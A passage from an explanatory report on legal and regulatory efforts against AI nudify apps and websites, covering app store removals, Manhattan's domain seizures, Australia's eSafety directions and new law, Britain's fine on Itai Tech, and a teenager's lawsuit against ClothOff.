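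Prosecutors can seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice, and do not have to prove that anyone suffered harm. The $25,000 figure is ten times what San Francisco could seek under the Unfair Competition Law. Victims can also sue for the defendant's profits, plus either their actual losses or a fixed sum of $1,500 to $50,000, which can rise to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

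Apple and Google could argue, among other defenses, that the primary purpose of a face-swap app is to swap faces, even if some customers use it for pornography. The city would probably answer with the apps' own marketing. One of the 13 apps advertised "free and uncensored" videos on its homepage, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. The city could also drop the presumption and try to prove directly that the companies knowingly helped, since that part of the law does not depend on an app's primary purpose.

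The earlier warnings from a watchdog group could matter here as evidence of what the companies knew. They do not start the 30-day clock, because the group is neither a prosecutor nor a victim. The city wrote in its letters that the companies had been on notice about the payments for almost a year, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

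Section 230 is probably the stronger defense, because app stores distribute software that other people wrote and AB 621 expressly exempts conduct that this federal law protects. Chiu's emphasis on payments may get around this defense, since Apple and Google take commissions themselves. No court has yet ruled on that argument in a case about nudify apps.

### What the stores removed

Google said it had removed all five apps and suspended hundreds of others with nudification features. Apple removed three of its eight apps and began closing their developers' accounts. It told the developers of four more to fix violations or face removal. Apple's statement did not account for the eighth app.

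The letters got at least eight apps removed without a lawsuit, much faster than the city's case against the websites had produced results. But 13 apps were a small part of the supply. TechSpot describes a study by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities who found 420 face-swap apps in the two stores and tested 155 of them. About 70 percent had no technical safeguard to stop users from putting a face on a nude image. None openly advertised itself as a nudification app, so a reviewer who read only the apps' descriptions would miss them all.

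In October 2026 Apple tightened its guidelines to ban apps that hide nudify features behind an ordinary photo-editing tool. Weeks later, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes. Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the change may be "empty talk" because Apple's rules already prohibited such apps. She is a campaign director at UltraViolet, the group that led the coalition's appeal in May, and in December she was still urging attorneys general to take on the app stores. The Wired report came too soon after the change to show whether Apple will enforce the new wording.

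Sherman also cites a Tech Transparency Project estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps. That total includes Grok, which people use for many other things, so it doesn't measure revenue from fake nudes alone. In two earlier investigations, the group estimated that about 100 apps had combined revenue of roughly $120 million, which includes money from customers who only wanted an innocent face swap.

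Removing every nudify ad and app from the major platforms would still leave the websites. Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, told Purnell that such action may have limited effect because many teenagers already reach nudify services directly or through messaging apps. More than half of the 557 American teenagers in his survey said they had used such a tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. *Sen. Ossoff Pressing Big Tech Over Sexual Exploitation of Children Online*, from Sen. Jon Ossoff's office, cites a study with a much lower figure, in which 11 percent of teenagers had learned that someone was sharing deepfake nudes of them. The questions differ, and a victim of a nudify tool may never see the image shared, but the gap is a reason not to treat Steel's figures as national rates.

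### Twelve domain names in Manhattan

On 14 September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized 12 website domain names under a court order. San Francisco, by comparison, had relied partly on registrars' voluntary help.

The Manhattan sites sold finished deepfake videos rather than nudify services. *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026) reports that the videos showed about 1,200 real people, mostly women in public life. This made the legal case simpler, because selling such videos to the public is plainly distribution. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that Bragg would not say whether arrests or charges would follow. His office said it would watch for the same sites under new names.

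## Regulators in Australia and Britain, and a victim's lawsuit, from September 2025

A regulator can act against a nudify service without identifying a victim, tracing a picture or first going to court. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, enforces binding rules for online companies under the country's Online Safety Act. Her office, eSafety, investigates a service and tells the operator what to fix. If the operator refuses, eSafety can seek a court penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

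### Codes, standards and two kinds of notice

The Australian rules are either codes, which industry bodies draft and eSafety registers, or standards, which eSafety writes itself. An operator that breaks a standard is immediately liable to a penalty, though eSafety can first issue a formal warning, which is a written finding that the service has broken the rule. An operator that breaks a code becomes liable only if it then disobeys a Direction to Comply, which orders it to meet the code by a deadline.

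eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* distinguishes the rules on unlawful material, such as child sexual exploitation material, from the newer Age-Restricted Material Codes. The newer codes aim to keep children away from content that is legal for adults, such as pornography. eSafety used the rules on unlawful material against a British company in 2025 and the age-restricted codes against other operators in 2026.

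### The warning to a British company

On 8 September 2025 eSafety announced that it had sent a formal warning to a UK company that ran two of the world's most-visited nudify sites. eSafety did not name the company, to avoid promoting it. The sites drew about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and eSafety found that pupils had used both to make fake nudes of their schoolmates.

In the previous 18 months, eSafety had received more reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images than in the seven years before that. Four in five of these reports involved female targets.

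eSafety found that the company had broken an industry standard because it lacked adequate safeguards against the creation of child sexual exploitation material. The sites advertised the undressing of "any girl" and had options called "schoolgirl" and "sex mode". eSafety's finding rested on missing safeguards. Those are much easier to prove than an operator's knowledge, which San Francisco has to show for most of its claims about minors.

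The company had withdrawn from Australia by 27 November, the date Cyber Daily gives for eSafety's statement. eSafety now counted three services instead of two but still estimated their combined Australian traffic at about 100,000 visits a month, so that figure is probably rough.

The company withdrew by geoblocking its sites, which refused visitors from Australia but stayed open to everyone else. It had some of the busiest nudify sites in the world, so 100,000 Australian visits were probably a small part of its business, and giving them up was far cheaper than risking a A$49.5 million penalty. A pupil could still get around the block with a VPN, a common tool that makes a visitor appear to be in another country.

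Inman Grant said she expected "a tangible impact" on the number of children who fall victim. That is plausible, since some pupils will give up at the first obstacle, but others may have switched to other services. Australian traffic to another large nudify service rose sharply in the six months to about March 2026, a period that includes the withdrawal. The timing is consistent with users moving from the blocked sites, but doesn't prove that they did.

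eSafety also put pressure on a supplier of the underlying technology. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, hosted models that Australians had downloaded and used to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms so that people who upload models must take steps to prevent this. The company must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can act against it if it does not. This could make new models harder to get, but it can't recall the copies that operators already have.

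### Fourteen days to keep children out

eSafety next targeted the service with the growing traffic, whose provider was in Argentina. By March 2026, the service was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect that month, and eSafety wrote to the provider soon afterward to ask about its safeguards but got no reply. In May, eSafety (2026) announced a Direction to Comply that gave the company 14 days to add protections against use by children. If the company missed the deadline, eSafety could seek penalties or order search engines to remove links to the site.

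The direction succeeded after the earlier letter had failed. On 26 June, eSafety announced that the service and two associated ones had closed to Australians, according to MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026). Visitors could still see a landing page, but its content was blurred and they could not log in. The services said they would stay closed until they had age checks.

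eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* also mentions a direction that it sent to a further nudify service in early June. That company promised to comply within three weeks. eSafety concluded that Australia's seven most widely used nudify services had now either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. This is a fair description of a quick campaign, but one of the seven had so far only made a promise, and three others had already come back.

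None of these cases had led to a fine by then. eSafety does take some companies to court when they refuse to comply. In August 2026 it took the messaging platform Telegram to Australia's Federal Court over pro-terror material, having begun enforcement the year before (So, 2026, *eSafety takes Telegram to Federal Court over pro-terror material’s presence*). No case against a nudify operator had yet shown whether eSafety could collect a large penalty from a small company overseas.

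### Protecting the child in the picture or the child at the keyboard

The three services that left Australia in November 2025 returned under a new owner with new safety measures, including mandatory age checks. Australian adults who pass the check can therefore use them again.

The standard in the first case covers images of children, whoever uploads them, while the age-restricted codes cover children who use the sites. Keeping pupils off these sites is worthwhile because many of the known victims are their classmates. The weakness of relying on age checks is that they do not protect a woman whose adult colleague uploads her photograph. They also do not stop an adult from uploading a picture of a child, which only a separate safeguard could do.

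Inman Grant said that age assurance was "by no means a silver bullet" and that nudify services had no positive use. But the age-restricted codes did not let her require a service to stop making fake nudes of adults for adult users.

### Australia's new powers

Just before the September 2025 warning, the Australian government announced that it intended to restrict nudify tools. At the time, developing, hosting or promoting them was not illegal in Australia, according to Women's Agenda's *Australia set to ban ‘nudify’ apps. How will it work?*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had proposed a bill making it a crime to download, use or supply tools built mainly to create child sexual abuse material, but the government did not adopt it. The government wanted to make technology companies responsible for preventing access to nudify tools, without affecting legitimate AI services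 based on consent.

It published a draft law a year later, on 8 September 2026. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would let the eSafety Commissioner act against any app or website if she had reasonable grounds to believe that it was designed or used mainly to generate fake nudes. She could then order an app store to remove the app, or order a store or search engine to remove links, advertising and information about the service. The store or search engine would have 24 hours to comply, unless she allowed more time, and could ask a tribunal to review her decision.

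The draft's test does not depend on the age of the user or the person in the picture, so it fills the gap that the age-restricted codes leave for adult victims. It also covers an app that calls itself a face-swapping tool if eSafety can show that people mostly use it to make fake nudes, which may be hard without the developer's data. A general image editor with some abusive users would fall outside the test.

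Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026 after the government reached a deal with the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The powers over nudify services were in force by 4 December. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* describes them as powers to issue removal and blocking notices. The September draft had no blocking notice in its part on fake nudes, so the final law may go further.

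Calling this a ban slightly overstates it if the final law otherwise follows the draft. The draft's part on fake nudes did not make it an offense to run a nudify service, and its notices went to app stores and search engines instead of operators. Removing links would make a site harder for new users to find but would not stop the many visitors who go straight to its address, so an effective power to block sites would matter more.

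The codes and standards behind eSafety's earlier cases may also be temporary. Under the draft law, a general duty of care for online services would replace them 12 months after formal approval. If the final law kept that timetable, from late 2027 eSafety will need to rely on the new duty and the new notices.

### Britain's fine for Itai Tech

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, can impose fines without going to court. It fined Itai Tech, which San Francisco is also suing. eSafety, Australia's regulator, has not named the British company it warned, which may or may not be Itai Tech.

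Ofcom opened an investigation into Itai Tech Ltd on 9 May 2025 because one of the company's nudify sites did not appear to have effective age checks (*Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*, 2025). Section 81 of Britain's Online Safety Act requires companies that publish pornography to use "highly effective" checks so that children cannot normally see it. Soon after the investigation opened, Itai Tech blocked visitors with UK internet addresses. Ofcom sent the company a formal request for information on 24 June, which it answered only after Ofcom issued a provisional decision against it on 17 September.

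On 20 November Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for the missing age checks and another £5,000 for failing to answer on time, for a total of about $72,000. Ofcom (2025) took the UK block into account when it set the larger fine. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026, though it continues to monitor the site.

Itai Tech was heading for a default judgment in San Francisco, but in Britain it paid within eight weeks. The most likely reason is that Ofcom was the regulator in the company's home country and could pursue it there. Ofcom also asked for much less. San Francisco wants to close the company's nudify sites permanently, while section 81 would have allowed the British site to stay open to adults if it had checked their ages. The block ended British access without requiring the company to change its service elsewhere.

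Britain's other laws on fake nudes mostly concern users and websites that host the images. In England and Wales, it is now an offense to intentionally create or request an intimate image of someone without her consent or a reasonable belief that she consents. Only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try it (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) lists Britain among the countries that now require removal of AI-generated non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. The British government has planned a ban on nudify tools, but it is unclear whether it is in force.

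### A teenager sues over ClothOff

Ofcom's fines go to the British Treasury, so a victim who wants a remedy of her own has to sue. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey did so with her parents in federal court. She alleges that in 2023, when she was 14, a male classmate used ClothOff to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude that kept her face. The picture then spread through group chats and social media, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*.

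She had first sued over the classmate's use of the service. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that she initially just wanted to know what had happened and which pictures he had used. But some of the claims were under federal child pornography laws, and people invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, so it became "extremely difficult to get information out of anybody", Vogt said.

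The new case names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, as the business behind ClothOff. It also names Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, siblings from Minsk, Belarus, and alleges that they developed the service and oversee its operations. An earlier Guardian investigation had linked the two to ClothOff. Vogt is working with John Langford and a media law clinic at Yale Law School.

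Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025) reports that the complaint accuses the defendants of offering to undress nearly anyone without the safeguards needed to prevent child sexual abuse material and NCII. Vogt believes that existing law is enough, including federal statutes and product liability, which holds makers responsible for harm from defective products. Unlike San Francisco's main claims, a product liability claim can focus on how the defendants designed the service, regardless of whether delivering a picture to a customer counts as distribution.

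ClothOff told Fox News that using it to create child sexual abuse material is "technically impossible" and that it blocks attempts to make images of minors or people who have not consented. It compared the criticism to the early reaction to Photoshop. The claim about consent is hard to believe because software can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, even if a filter might recognize many pictures of young children.

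The plaintiff wants the court to make the owners delete all the images and shut the service down. That would go much further than a geoblock. It might also affect other brands, because the complaint alleges that several nudify services run on ClothOff's software. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, her lawyers could find out which ones.

The lawsuit against ClothOff may never reach a ruling. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reported in January 2026 that even finding the defendants had been a challenge. Both major app stores had removed ClothOff and most social platforms had banned it, but it remained available on the web and through the messaging app Telegram. No ruling against its alleged owners is publicly known as of December 2026.

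### One service, two alleged owners

San Francisco attributes the ClothOff sites to Sol Ecom, a California company that the New Jersey complaint does not appear to name. Both claims could be partly right, since one company may hold a domain name or collect payments while other people own the software. Some nudify services divide their business this way. The sites could also have changed owners, or one legal team could have identified the wrong company.

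Two well-resourced teams, one with a city's investigative powers and the other with a law school clinic, have reached different conclusions about who owns ClothOff, one of the best-known nudify services. The city does not claim first-hand knowledge of Sol Ecom's link to ClothOff, and if it is mistaken, a settlement with Sol Ecom could leave ClothOff running. If the New Jersey complaint is mistaken, the teenager's lawyers are looking for the wrong people in Belarus and the British Virgin Islands.
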